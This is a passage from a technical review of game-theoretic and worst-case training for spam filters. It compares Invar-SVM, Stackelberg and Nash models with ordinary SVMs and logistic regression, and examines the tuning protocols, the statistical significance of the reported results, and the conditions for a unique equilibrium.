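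The worst deletion depends on the weights w, so the learner must recompute it whenever w changes. Globerson and Roweis merged the opponent's choice and the learner's into a single quadratic program, but this needs a variable for every term in every training email. With 4,000 emails and 206,908 terms, that is more than 800 million variables. Teo and colleagues instead use an algorithm that finds the worst version of each email for the current weights, adds it to a list of cases the filter must handle, refits the filter and repeats until no email produces a significantly worse case. The worst-case loss is convex in w, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Brückner and Scheffer could not guarantee this for their Stackelberg model with logistic loss.

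In the scaling version, the opponent multiplies word counts by factors between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. With l = 0.5 and u = 1.5, halving the count of "pills" lowers the example's score by 0.7, multiplying "meeting" by 1.5 lowers it by 0.55, and halving "free" lowers it by only 0.45. For K = 2, the opponent therefore changes "pills" and "meeting", the score falls to 1.05, and the loss is zero. The limits matter a great deal, since with u = 8 the change to "meeting" alone would lower the score by 7.7.

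Neither version lets the opponent add a word the email did not already contain, because any multiple of zero is zero. So the guarantee does not cover the old trick of adding innocent words.

In the original formulation, the opponent also changes legitimate mail, deleting the words that make it look most innocent. In their 2012 comparison, Brückner and colleagues let the opponent delete words only from spam.

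### What the original experiments tested

Globerson and Roweis began with artificial data in which one of twenty features was far more informative than the rest. As they raised the probability of deleting that feature from the test examples, the ordinary SVM's error rose while the worst-case learner's stayed roughly constant. They then trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random, and again the worst-case learner lost less accuracy.

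Globerson and Roweis tested spam filters on SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, and on 5,000 emails with 185 terms from one researcher's own mailbox. Each filter was trained on only 50 emails. On the personal mail, the worst-case learner beat the SVM until about 20 terms were deleted, after which both did no better than labelling every email legitimate. The worst-case learner was designed to handle deleted terms, so the results without deletions are more informative. On SpamBase, it beat the SVM even with no terms deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that either the data changed over time or the SVM overfitted its small training set.

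A larger test used mail from the 2006 ECML Discovery Challenge, a research competition. The 4,000 training emails came from one inbox and the 7,500 test emails from three others, and nobody altered the test mail. Teo and colleagues ran the test first. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* repeated it with different preprocessing, so the two sets of results differ for the same methods.

| Experiment | Ordinary SVM | Worst-case, deletion | Worst-case, scaling |
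|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues, accuracy | 74.75% | 81.73% | 83.71% |
| Teo and colleagues, AUC | 83.63% | 87.79% | 89.14% |
| *Dataset Shift* chapter, accuracy | 77.20% | 86.63% | not tested |
| *Dataset Shift* chapter, AUC | 90.02% | 94.03% | not tested |

In the chapter's version, worst-case training cut the error rate from 22.8% to 13.4%. This is the best evidence in the original papers that worst-case training helps on real mail. However, the filter only had to handle differences between one person's inbox and other people's, and it may not do as well against a spammer who has had three years to react.

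Dekel and colleagues built two further worst-case learners. They give each feature a value that reflects how informative it is, and the adversary may remove any set of features whose total value stays below a limit. They also cap the size of every weight, which forces the classifier to rely on many features. They tested the learners on SpamBase, a breast cancer data set and two collections of handwritten digits, with features deleted or corrupted by noise.

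Their learners beat both the SVM and the method of Teo and colleagues on the digits. On SpamBase, the learners beat the SVM but only matched Teo's method. The researchers suggest that the 57 terms in SpamBase contain too little redundancy to leave room for improvement. They argue that a spammer who ruins one feature after another will eventually force the provider to retrain, but that a filter relying on many features lasts longer.

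None of these papers sorted email by date, so the evidence on dated mail comes from research on equilibrium models. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 time-ordered test, preparing for an unrealistic opponent was still much better than preparing for none. Invar-SVM was significantly better than the ordinary SVM on 64 of 80 slices and worse on 2, and better than logistic regression on 41 and worse on 3. It trailed Nash logistic regression but came close to the Stackelberg model with linear loss, which beat it on 23 slices and lost to it on 20.

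### Where worst-case and equilibrium training coincide

If the data generator's loss is the exact opposite of the learner's, the two approaches partly coincide. Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 theorem covers this case and reduces finding a unique Nash equilibrium to solving a single minimax problem. Let J(w, x′) be the joint cost in that problem, the learner's cost minus the rewriting penalty Ω₊₁(x, x′).

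The rewriting penalty does not depend on w, so for a fixed x′ the same w minimises both J and the learner's cost. For a fixed w, J equals the learner's penalty on large weights minus the data generator's cost. That penalty does not depend on x′, so the x′ that minimises the data generator's cost maximises J. At an equilibrium, the learner cannot lower J by changing w alone, and the data generator cannot raise it by changing x′ alone, so the equilibrium solves the minimax problem for J.

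This kind of equilibrium learner therefore has a guarantee too. If J* is the value of J at the equilibrium, the learner's cost under any other change x′ is at most J* + Ω₊₁(x, x′), whatever the attacker's reasons. The protection weakens gradually as the attacker rewrites more, whereas Invar-SVM protects fully against changes of up to K words and not at all beyond that. The theorem requires a unique equilibrium, which Brückner and Scheffer could not guarantee when the losses are opposed.

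The Stackelberg model with worst-case loss reduces to an SVM for invariances when the learner uses the hinge loss. Brückner and Scheffer show this by replacing the penalty for rewriting emails with a limit on how far each email may move. The learner then minimises the largest loss within that limit. This limit is a distance rather than a number of words, but the general method of Teo and colleagues accepts any set of permitted changes for which a program can find the worst one.

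In practice, Invar-SVM still beat the Stackelberg model with worst-case loss 39:10 in the 2011 test, although that model's training difficulties may explain part of the gap.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, found a similar overlap in a game where the defender faces one of several types of attacker and knows only how likely each type is. Each type has its own gains from succeeding and losses from being caught. The defender may use any classifier or choose among several at random. The attacker's gain is the defender's loss, but the defender also loses from false alarms.

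The attacker's move does not affect the defender's loss from false alarms, so adding that loss to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's choices. Any equilibrium strategy for the defender must therefore be a min-max strategy, one that maximises its worst-case average payoff over the attacker types.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the result with 284,807 credit card transactions. The modelled fraudster gains the amount of an undetected transaction, and the bank loses a fraction of the amount of any honest transaction it blocks. When that fraction is 0.006, the defender flags a €700 transaction with a probability of about 0.9. At 0.074, the probability falls to about 0.1. Roussillon and Loiseau replaced the real frauds with attacks from the model, so the example shows the strategy but does not test whether it catches more fraud. The assumption that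 attacker and defender have exactly opposed interests is also more plausible for a bank that must refund stolen money than for an email provider.

### The reply about honest senders

Proponents of equilibrium training reply that the worst case misrepresents honest senders, who want the same outcome as the recipient and have no reason to make their mail look like spam.

Brückner and Scheffer checked whether their Stackelberg model with logistic loss reflects this difference by counting the words that the modelled data generator added to or deleted from an average email.

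| Attacker-cost parameter ρ₊₁ | Words changed per legitimate email | Words changed per spam email |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 32.2 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 1024 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The model hardly changes legitimate mail, although no rule forbids it. This is a larger advantage over the original worst-case formulation than over the 2012 version of Invar-SVM, which already restricts the opponent to spam. The counts describe modelled senders, and real ones may behave differently. Brückner and Scheffer mention newsletter publishers, who have to word their messages carefully to avoid filters. The last column also raises the original objection again, since a provider that does not know the attacker's costs cannot tell whether to prepare for a spammer who changes two words or one who changes thirty.

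## The case that an ordinary classifier is enough

A provider that doesn't know whether spammers will change two words or thirty could decide not to model them. The ordinary filters that performed worse than the game models in 2011 and 2012 were each trained on 400 emails, never updated, and tested on mail that arrived up to seven years later. A provider can change those conditions without using a game model. On this view, a well-chosen margin, more training emails or regular retraining would give an ordinary classifier most of the game models' gains.

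### A game that reduces to an SVM

The Stackelberg model with linear loss supports this view with a piece of algebra. Its data generator lowers every score by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ₊₁, when all emails count equally. If the learner uses the hinge loss, its loss on email xᵢ is

max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − κ))

which is zero exactly when

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 + yᵢκ

A spam email therefore has to score at least 1 + κ, and a legitimate email must score no higher than −(1 − κ). In the running example, ‖w‖² = 4 and ρ₊₁ = 8, so κ = 0.5. The margin is 1.5 for spam and 0.5 for legitimate mail, whereas an ordinary SVM requires 1 for both. A spam email that scores 1.2 has no loss under the ordinary SVM but a loss of 0.3 here. A legitimate email that scores −0.7 has a loss of 0.3 under the ordinary SVM and none here.

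Brückner and Scheffer identified this as the SVM with uneven margins. *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation* (Li and Shawe-Taylor, 2003) had introduced that method for sorting news stories by topic, where nobody tries to evade the classifier. For every κ of zero or more in that method, some attacker-cost parameter and email weights produce an equivalent game. The larger spam margin makes sense if spam will change a lot and legitimate mail will hardly change. As ρ₊₁ grows, κ approaches zero and the model becomes an ordinary SVM.

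The algebra also shows that assuming a very strong attacker can make the filter block legitimate email. With the same weights and ρ₊₁ = 2, κ is 2, and a legitimate email that scores 0.8 adds nothing to the learner's loss, because the learner assumes its sender will lower the score to −1.2. Most real senders of legitimate mail won't rewrite anything, so the filter will block that email.

### Why the effect is close to moving the threshold

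If κ stays fixed at 0.5 while the learner chooses w, training fits the rule "flag the email if w·x − 0.5 is positive", which is an ordinary linear classifier with an offset of −0.5. The offset only represents the rewriting that the learner expects, so on real mail the provider drops it and flags every email for which w·x is positive. This threshold is 0.5 lower than that of the rule fitted to the old mail.

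If an SVM has an adjustable offset b, training it with uneven margins gives exactly the same w as ordinary training and adds κ to every score, because the requirement yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + yᵢκ is the same as yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b − κ) ≥ 1. Li and Shawe-Taylor prove this for any ratio of the two margins, up to a rescaling. The same substitution works for the logistic loss, which the learner used in the 2011 experiments.

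Two features of the 2011 model make the match approximate. First, its classifier has no adjustable offset, so the weights have to adapt to the fixed shift. Second, κ grows with ‖w‖², so larger weights raise the loss on spam emails inside the margin and lower it on legitimate ones. Because the spam margin is wider, more spam than legitimate mail usually lies inside its margin, and the net effect is an extra penalty on large weights. A designer can give an ordinary classifier both a lower threshold and a stronger penalty on large weights.

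The F-measure can reward a lower threshold even when the filter has learned nothing new about which emails are spam. Take eight later emails:

- four spam emails with scores of 1.8, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.2;
- four legitimate emails with scores of 0.3, −0.6, −1.4 and −2.0.

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches two spam emails and blocks no legitimate ones, so the F-measure is 0.67. With a threshold of 0, it catches all four spam emails and blocks one legitimate email, and the F-measure rises to 0.89. The AUC is 0.94 both times, because the spam email scores higher than the legitimate one in 15 of the 16 pairs, and changing the threshold doesn't affect this.

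The share of spam in the test mail adds to this effect. Each training sample is half spam, but spam makes up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the four corpora. Lowering the threshold therefore tends to catch more additional spam per legitimate email blocked than it would in the training sample.

The 2011 results fit this explanation fairly well. The linear-loss model beat the ordinary SVM on 54 slices of later mail and lost on 6, and it beat logistic regression 48:6. The logistic-loss model did only somewhat better against the same opponents, at 69:6 and 57:5. When the two models were compared directly, the logistic-loss model won on 23 slices and lost on 10, with no significant difference on the other 47. So a model that is nearly a change of threshold achieved much of the advantage over ordinary training. But Brückner and Scheffer did not test an ordinary filter with a lowered threshold,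 which would have shown how much the game added.

The 2009 experiment is evidence against the threshold explanation, because its game models beat the ordinary filters on AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. But those were different models, and their lead was small.

### How well a tuned threshold works without an opponent

Li and Shawe-Taylor compared uneven margins with simpler remedies on the Reuters-21578 collection of news stories. They trained one classifier for each of 90 topics on 9,603 documents. The number of relevant documents per topic ranged from one to thousands. Each figure in the table is the F-measure averaged over a group of topics.

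| Method | All 90 topics | 10 largest | 30 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.401 | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| SVM with separate penalties for errors on each class | 0.436 | 0.862 | 0.000 |
| SVM with a tuned threshold | 0.644 | 0.874 | 0.462 |
| SVM with uneven margins | 0.650 | 0.872 | 0.484 |

Tuning the threshold after ordinary training gave almost all the benefit of a tuned margin. That benefit was also mostly limited to topics with few relevant training documents. When the researchers kept between 2 and 1,500 of one topic's 1,650 relevant documents for training, the benefit shrank as they kept more.

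The best threshold for a spam filter depends on changes that have not happened yet, so a designer can't find it by cross-validation on old mail. Cross-validation works for a news classifier because later stories resemble earlier ones. A designer who lowers the spam threshold by hand has to guess κ, much as the designer of the game has to guess ρ₊₁. The ordinary classifier still has a practical advantage, because a provider needs far fewer new labelled emails to correct one threshold than to relearn all the weights.

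### More training emails

The benefit also shrinks in the spam experiments. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on samples that doubled in size from 50 to 3,200 emails from the service provider's corpus, and measured the F-measure on later mail. The game models, apart from the one with worst-case loss, did significantly better than the ordinary SVM and logistic regression, but the gap narrowed as the samples grew. Brückner and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with Nash logistic regression and the Nash SVM, found the same pattern, and concluded that these models help most with small to medium samples.

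If an ordinary filter's only weakness is that spammers later change their messages, training it on more old mail should not help much. In the main experiments, all training emails come from the oldest 4,000 in the corpus, so a sample of 3,200 is no more recent than a sample of 50. If the learning curves were produced the same way, the game models' shrinking lead over the ordinary filter as the sample grows suggests that part of that lead came from performing better with little data. A stronger penalty on large weights might have the same effect. Alternatively, a large sample may already contain many of the message variants that a game model has to generate.

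One Nash algorithm took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. It needs only a few iterations, but each involves solving several optimisation problems. The other Nash algorithm avoids these nested problems but often needs several thousand iterations. In the 2011 experiments, the difference in running time grew with the sample size, and the game model with linear loss was the fastest of the game models by a clear margin.

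Training that takes 150 times as long matters little if ordinary training takes a second. But if ordinary training takes ten minutes, the slower method needs 25 hours, and the provider can no longer retrain every day. Researchers are still working on better solvers. For example, *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) applies new methods to a spam filter trained on one corpus and tested on that corpus and three others. Faster solvers would weaken the objection about running time, but they would not by themselves increase the game-trained classifiers' lead, which shrinks with more data.

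### Retraining on new mail

Brückner and colleagues compare regular retraining to playing the simultaneous game repeatedly, and the comparison fits how providers update filters. In each round, the provider releases a new filter and the spammers write their next campaign, neither having seen what the other has prepared. The provider then retrains the filter on that campaign.

Brückner also had a practical reason for treating each round as a separate game. If the players minimised their costs over the whole sequence and learned each other's habits, the game would be hard to solve, and testing it would require a real spammer who plays for several rounds. With separate games, a provider could still combine the two approaches by computing a new equilibrium at every update, but the experiments did not try this.

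A provider that retrained at the end of each slice would use each filter only on the next slice. Nineteen of the twenty slices therefore test filters older than any it would use. The near-tie on TREC 2007, where all the mail arrived within about three months, suggests that ordinary filters lose little over a short period. A parameter test from 2012 also supports this. The assumed strength of the attacker barely affected the F-measure on the 2,000 emails directly after the training portion, but affected it much more on later mail.

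Newer work shows the same pattern over longer periods. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, combined two TREC collections into 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007. They trained on the oldest 2,000 and tested each later year separately. Their Stackelberg learner is trained against an opponent that generates new spam instead of altering old messages. Up to 2001 it was no better than logistic regression, and generally worse, and it was better only in later years. On fake product reviews, it was equal or worse in 2004 and 2005 and better afterwards.

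The researchers expected the weak start because the simulated spam in the training set probably did not resemble the mail of the early years. The game model therefore helped only after a delay of years, by which time a provider would have updated an ordinary filter many times.

A later version gives more favourable results. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) requires the opponent's messages to stay similar to real ones. It scores filters by P4, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for both spam and legitimate mail. With the best settings for each year, its filter beat logistic regression in every test year on both data sets, but a provider cannot know in advance which settings will be best for a future year. In separate runs from 100 random starting points, the median filter differed little from logistic regression. The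 distance between their yearly P4 scores, taken over all test years together, was 0.007 to 0.021, depending on the settings.

Both studies compare game-trained classifiers with logistic regression trained once. A fair test of the retraining argument would update an ordinary filter and a game-trained filter on the same schedule, with the same new emails, and count the spam that each lets through between updates. The spam experiments of 2009, 2011 and 2012 and the two by Benfield and colleagues do not include such a test. Brückner knew the ordinary practice well, having entered the 2006 TREC spam competition with Peter Haider and Tobias Scheffer. The competition had a task on periodic retraining, and their entry used a fast linear learner that could train on millions of emails.

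### Retraining on simulated attacks

A provider can also retrain before any new campaign arrives, by simulating the spammers' responses. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, do this with any standard learning algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on the available emails.
2. For each spam email, simulate the change that best lowers its score for the least rewriting cost.
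3. Add every changed email that is new to the training set, labelled as spam.
4. Repeat until the simulation produces no new emails.

For example, if adding "meeting" gets a message about pills past the first filter, the changed message joins the training set as spam, and "meeting" becomes weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. The next simulation then looks for a different weakness. In the experiments, the process stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

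They prove that the final training loss in this procedure is an upper bound on the lowest loss any learner could reach in the Stackelberg game. When the procedure stops, the training set contains each spam email's best response to the final filter, along with the original emails and all earlier responses. Since no email can have a negative loss, the final training loss is at least as large as the loss the learner would suffer if every spammer made that best response. Ordinary training therefore lowers the upper bound. The proof requires that the simulation finds the spammers' true best responses and that the learner keeps all the old ones.

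On Enron mail with 30 yes-or-no features, the retrained filters scored nearly as high an F-measure as an algorithm that directly minimises the loss under attack. That algorithm ran far more slowly and could handle only about 10 to 30 features. Retraining worked with 2,000 features and with logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks, and it never did significantly worse than ordinary training on unchanged emails.

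This is good evidence against the need for a special solver. It is weaker evidence on whether a provider needs a game at all, because the simulation assumes how hard rewriting is, and in the main tests the attacks came from the same kind of simulation. Li and colleagues also used data from a laboratory study in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. People were much less effective than the simulated attackers, and a filter retrained on a model of their behaviour caught more of their attempts than an ordinary SVM did. None of these tests used spam from a later period.

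Retraining on poorly simulated attacks can make a detector easier to evade. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that a neural-network detector of Android malware withstood 59% of evasion attempts before retraining and 81% after retraining on the same attack. Retraining on one simulated attack that altered only the detector's numerical features lowered its resistance by 8 percentage points.

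### Late and scarce labels

Supporters of game models can reply that retraining on real mail needs labels, which arrive late for a new campaign because someone has to report or inspect the messages first. Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 messages an hour for 24 hours, and the provider needs 18 hours to collect labels, retrain and check the new filter. The update can stop at most the last 600,000 of 2.4 million messages, and it helps against the next campaign only as far as that campaign resembles this one. A game-trained filter may catch some of a new campaign's first messages.

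Brückner's filters that adapted to unlabelled mail beat ordinary logistic regression on only one of the four corpora, so unlabelled mail does not solve the problem. The learning curves also support the reply, because a new campaign begins with few labelled examples and the game models had their largest lead on small samples. But those samples contained old mail, and a few labelled messages from the new campaign might help an ordinary filter more than hundreds of old ones.

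The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the spammers' best response as a map from each possible filter to the data that would follow its release. The designer of a game has to specify this map in advance and may get it wrong. A provider that retrains observes the data that actually follows, but only for filters it has already released and only after some of the spam has reached its users.

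## How the baselines were tuned and scored

Training finds a filter's word weights, but researchers must choose the training settings. An ordinary SVM or logistic regression has one such setting, the regularisation parameter ρ₋₁. A game model also has the attacker-cost parameter ρ₊₁, and Invar-SVM has K, the number of words its opponent may change. A badly chosen value can make a good method score worse than a weaker one, so a comparison is fair only if the researchers chose the values equally well for every method. The three main papers, all from the University of Potsdam, each use a different procedure to choose these values.

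### Three tuning protocols

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer tried a grid of parameter values and kept those with the best AUC in five-fold cross-validation, which trains a filter on four fifths of the emails, tests it on the rest, and repeats until each fifth has been the test set once. They ran the cross-validation on the 6,000 oldest emails of each corpus, although each final filter trained on only 200 of them. They also plotted the AUC on later private mail against the attacker's parameter, with K from 1 to 160 for Invar-SVM. The vertical axis covers only 0.988 to 1, so none of the plotted settings appears to have made much difference to the ranking of emails.

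In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tuned each method separately on each sample of 400 training emails, using five-fold cross-validation. They therefore trained each candidate filter on 320 emails and scored it on the other 80. They did not say which measure they used to choose between settings.

In 2012, Brückner and colleagues tuned the settings by training on 400 of the 2,000 oldest emails and scoring each combination on 400 emails from the next 2,000. They hoped this slightly later mail would already show some of the spammers' changes.

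| Paper | Mail used for tuning | Measure used for tuning | Measure on later mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | five-fold cross-validation on the 6,000 oldest emails | AUC | AUC |
| 2011 | five-fold cross-validation within the 400 training emails | not stated | F-measure |
| 2012 | 400 emails from the 2,000 that follow the training portion | likelihood | F-measure |

Cross-validation on a single stretch of mail favours settings that suit unchanged mail, because the spam in the held-out fifth was written at the same time as the spam in the rest. A learner that prepares for a strong attacker is usually slightly less accurate on such mail, so cross-validation pushes ρ₊₁ up, towards a weak attacker, and K down. This puts the game models and Invar-SVM at a disadvantage, which makes the game models' wins in 2009 and 2011 more credible.

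Tuning on this month's mail may handicap the ordinary filters, because the best ρ₋₁ for that mail may be too small for mail that arrives two years later, when some of the words the filter relies on have disappeared. A game model is partly protected against this because it trains on changed emails. None of the three papers reports how well an ordinary filter does with the best ρ₋₁ for the later mail, which would show how much of the gap between the ordinary filters and the game models better tuning could close.

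The 2012 paper also tuned by likelihood but reported the F-measure. Likelihood rises when a filter gives high probabilities to correct decisions and falls when it makes confident mistakes, while the F-measure counts only the decisions. Suppose a filter gives two spam emails the scores 2 and −0.5, catching one and missing the other. Doubling every weight changes the scores to 4 and −1. The decisions and the F-measure stay the same, but the total logistic loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, rises from 1.10 to 1.33. Tuning by likelihood would therefore select the smaller weights, even though the choice doesn't affect the reported result. An SVM's score is also not a probability, so computing its likelihood requires a conversion, which Brückner and colleagues did not describe.

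### Why recent mail did not reveal the attacker's costs

Brückner and colleagues repeated their 2012 tuning experiment ten times on each of the four corpora, comparing the F-measure on the held-out mail with the F-measure on all the later mail. On all four corpora, the value of the learner's parameter ρ₋₁ chosen on the held-out mail was close to the best one for the later mail. The attacker-cost parameter ρ₊₁ made a clear difference only on the later mail. The researchers concluded that ρ₊₁ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the later period or some other knowledge of the senders.

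The dates help explain this. Assuming mail arrived at an even rate, 2,000 emails cover about 12 days of the service provider's corpus and about six weeks of the mailing lists. The provider's test mail continues for almost three years. Spam that is two weeks newer than the training set contains few of the changes that ρ₊₁ is meant to describe, so modelling a strong attacker or a weak one gives nearly the same held-out score.

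For the remaining experiments, the researchers fixed ρ₊₁ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM on all corpora. They explained that these values generally did best on the held-out mail for a wide range of ρ₋₁. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that ρ₊₁ barely mattered on that mail, which means the choice rested on very small differences. The same kind of search gave K = 25 for Invar-SVM. The researchers had also computed the settings that were best on the test mail, and they state that they did not use these later. But they plotted the held-out and test curves together, and a researcher who has seen both can lean towards a value without intending to. Using the same two values on all four corpora left much less room for this than tuning separately on each corpus would have.

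Fixing the values this way may also favour the Nash models over Invar-SVM, because only they can partly adjust if the corpora need different amounts of preparation. In a Nash model, the amount of rewriting depends on the filter's weights as well as on ρ₊₁. With ρ₊₁ = 8, the data generator in Nash logistic regression added or deleted about 54 words per spam email on the provider's mail but about 20 on the mailing lists. Brückner attributes such differences to the learner's parameter, for which cross-validation chose a different value on each corpus. Invar-SVM's opponent deleted 24 or 25 words on every corpus.

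A provider with several years of stored mail could do better by training on the first months, choosing ρ₊₁ on mail from a year later, and keeping the final year for the test. All the corpora except TREC 2007 cover a long enough period for this, but none of the three papers tried it.

### Baselines that changed places

The rankings reversed between the 2011 and 2012 papers. Both use the same kind of time-ordered test on the same four corpora, so the ordinary filters should perform about equally well in both. The table gives significant wins and losses on the 80 slices. Its middle column comes from the earlier version of the 2012 paper, in which Brückner and colleagues used FDROP as the worst-case learner.

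| Comparison | 2011 | Earlier version of the 2012 paper | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM against logistic regression | 6:44 | 40:2 | 40:2 |
| Worst-case learner against SVM | 64:2 | 16:13 | 20:30 |
| Worst-case learner against logistic regression | 41:3 | 22:7 | 29:19 |
| Worst-case learner used | Invar-SVM, scaling | FDROP, deletion | Invar-SVM, deletion |

The published 2012 text ranks Invar-SVM above the ordinary SVM, although the SVM won that comparison 30:20. The earlier version ranked FDROP above the SVM, and its counts supported that ranking. The ranking was probably left unchanged when Invar-SVM replaced FDROP as a baseline.

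The switch from scaling word counts to deleting words could explain the worst-case learner's decline, since the two versions prepare for different attacks. It cannot explain the reversal between the SVM and logistic regression, because neither is trained against an opponent. It also does not explain why FDROP and the deletion version of Invar-SVM did so differently compared with the same SVM, since in theory the two solve nearly the same problem. That difference more likely comes from the software or the choice of ρ₋₁.

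The other possible explanation for the different rankings is tuning. Brückner's thesis describes five-fold cross-validation within the 400 training emails for every method in the Stackelberg chapter, as in the 2011 paper. But the counts among the baselines in that chapter match those in the 2012 paper, with the SVM beating logistic regression 40:2. The same procedure, as described, therefore produced both rankings. The 2012 paper's likelihood criterion may be responsible, or some implementation detail that none of the publications mentions.

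The thesis reports the same counts among the three Stackelberg models as in 2011, so these are almost certainly the same filters. Any change in their record against a baseline must therefore come from the baseline.

| Stackelberg model, by data generator's loss | Against SVM, 2011 and thesis | Against logistic regression, 2011 and thesis | Against Invar-SVM, 2011 and thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 69:6, then 63:5 | 57:5, then 68:5 | 30:18, then 56:1 |
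| Linear | 54:6, then 51:9 | 48:6, then 54:7 | 23:20, then 40:5 |
| Worst-case | 50:8, then 26:11 | 29:0, then 36:6 | 10:39, then 36:24 |

By this measure, the SVM became stronger between the two experiments, logistic regression somewhat weaker, and Invar-SVM much weaker. The model with worst-case loss, which was unchanged, lost to Invar-SVM 10:39 in 2011 and then beat it 36:24.

The game models still outperform the stronger of the two ordinary filters by a wide margin in both experiments. That filter was logistic regression in 2011 and the SVM in 2012.

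The advantage over worst-case training is much less secure. Against the 2011 version of Invar-SVM, the Stackelberg model performed about the same with linear loss and modestly better with logistic loss. Most of the large advantages come from comparisons with the weaker 2012 version. An advocate of worst-case training could fairly ask for a rerun against the scaling version, tuned as carefully as the Nash models.

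The ranking of the game models also depends on the baselines. Nash logistic regression had the better record against the 2011 baselines, but the Stackelberg model with logistic loss did better against all three 2012 baselines. Against logistic regression, for example, its record was 68:5, compared with 59:5 for Nash logistic regression. Nash logistic regression may also have changed between the two years, since its ρ₊₁ was fixed in 2012.

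The change from 6:44 to 40:2 shows that two ordinary filters, neither of which models a spammer, can differ significantly on more than half of the slices, and that the direction of the difference can depend on details the papers barely describe. A lopsided count is therefore weak evidence about what caused it. The papers' most useful comparisons are between a game model and the same learner without an opponent, but these too are fair only if both had equally good settings.

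### How much evidence 80 comparisons contain

The paired t-test behind each win compares 20 pairs of F-measures and calls a difference significant when

|d̄| / (s / √20) > 2.09

where d̄ is the average difference and s its standard deviation. A method therefore wins a slice if its average lead exceeds about 0.47 standard deviations. With 100 training samples instead of 20, a lead of 0.20 standard deviations would be enough. The researchers could have produced more wins by training more filters, without any filter getting better.

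The test also accounts only for variation in the draw of 400 training emails. A significant result means that the same method would probably win again on that slice with another 400 emails drawn from the same old mail. It doesn't show that the method would win on another provider's mail.

Even the samples overlap. If 70% of the 4,000 oldest emails are spam, which is typical of these corpora, two samples share about 14 of their 200 spam emails and 33 of their 200 legitimate ones. The t-test treats the 20 differences as independent, so it somewhat overstates how certain the result is.

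The larger problem is adding up the slices, which share the same 20 filters. If one method happens to learn better weights from the early mail, it will probably lead on many slices, and neighbouring slices often contain the same campaigns. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a feel for the effect. If the outcomes on m slices have an average correlation r, they carry about as much information as

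m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With m = 20 and r = 0.1, each corpus is worth about 7 independent comparisons, and the four together about 28. With r = 0.5, the total falls to about 8. The papers do not report r, and the true number could be anywhere between 4 and 80.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the results are independent. If all 65 significant results behind the count of 57 to 8 were independent, chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in a billion experiments. If each corpus counted only once, chance would produce even a sweep of all four one time in eight.

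The tables also pool the corpora, so the counts don't show where each method won. Invar-SVM's 20:30 against the SVM in 2012 could mean that it won every slice of one corpus and lost most slices of two others, or that the two methods traded wins on every corpus. A provider would draw different conclusions from the two cases. The plotted curves give some idea of the pattern. The 2012 table also covers 15 pairs of methods, and hence 1,200 tests, and neither it nor the 2011 table is corrected for the number of tests. This matters little for a count like 72:0 but more for one like 16:14.

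A table of average F-measures for each corpus, with the differences between methods and a range for each, would have been more informative. Repeating the experiment from several starting dates would have helped even more.

### When the game has only one equilibrium

The Nash models have a further tuning problem, because some settings may give the game several equilibria. In that case, two runs on the same emails can produce different filters.

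Brückner and colleagues guarantee a unique equilibrium for Nash logistic regression if

ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ n Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ

where the c are the weights that the two players give to each email. With equal weights of 1/n, the sum has n terms of 1/n² each, so the right-hand side is 1 and the condition becomes ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ ≥ 1. The Nash SVM needs a product strictly greater than 1.

The bound comes from comparing two forces. Each player's penalty pulls that player towards one definite move. At the same time, each player's best move shifts when the other's does, and if these reactions are strong enough, the players can settle in more than one place. In the proof, the penalties contribute 4ρ₋₁ρ₊₁/n. The reactions contribute

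Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ (ℓ′₋₁,ᵢ + ℓ′₊₁,ᵢ)²

where ℓ′ is the slope of each player's loss on email i. For logistic losses, the two slopes add up to less than 2, so with equal weights this sum is less than n · 4/n² = 4/n. The penalties win whenever ρ₋₁ρ₊₁ is at least 1.

Under this condition, a designer who chooses a small ρ₊₁ because they expect spammers to rewrite a lot must also choose a large ρ₋₁. With ρ₊₁ = 8, Nash logistic regression needs ρ₋₁ of at least 0.125, and with ρ₊₁ = 2, the Nash SVM needs more than 0.5. The researchers find this sensible because a learner should not fit its training emails too closely when they are a poor guide to future ones.

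In a 2009 theorem, Brückner and Scheffer claimed a unique equilibrium for any strictly convex penalties, however weak, as long as the two losses were convex and smooth and moved in opposite directions as the score rose. Christian Kanzow, who then became a co-author of the 2012 paper, found a mistake in the proof. Brückner and Scheffer had split a matrix into two parts, shown that each part has positive eigenvalues, and concluded that the whole matrix is positive definite. That step fails for matrices that are not symmetric. For example, if A has the rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and B has the rows (1, 0) and (4, 1), both have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has the rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and the eigenvalues 6 and −2.

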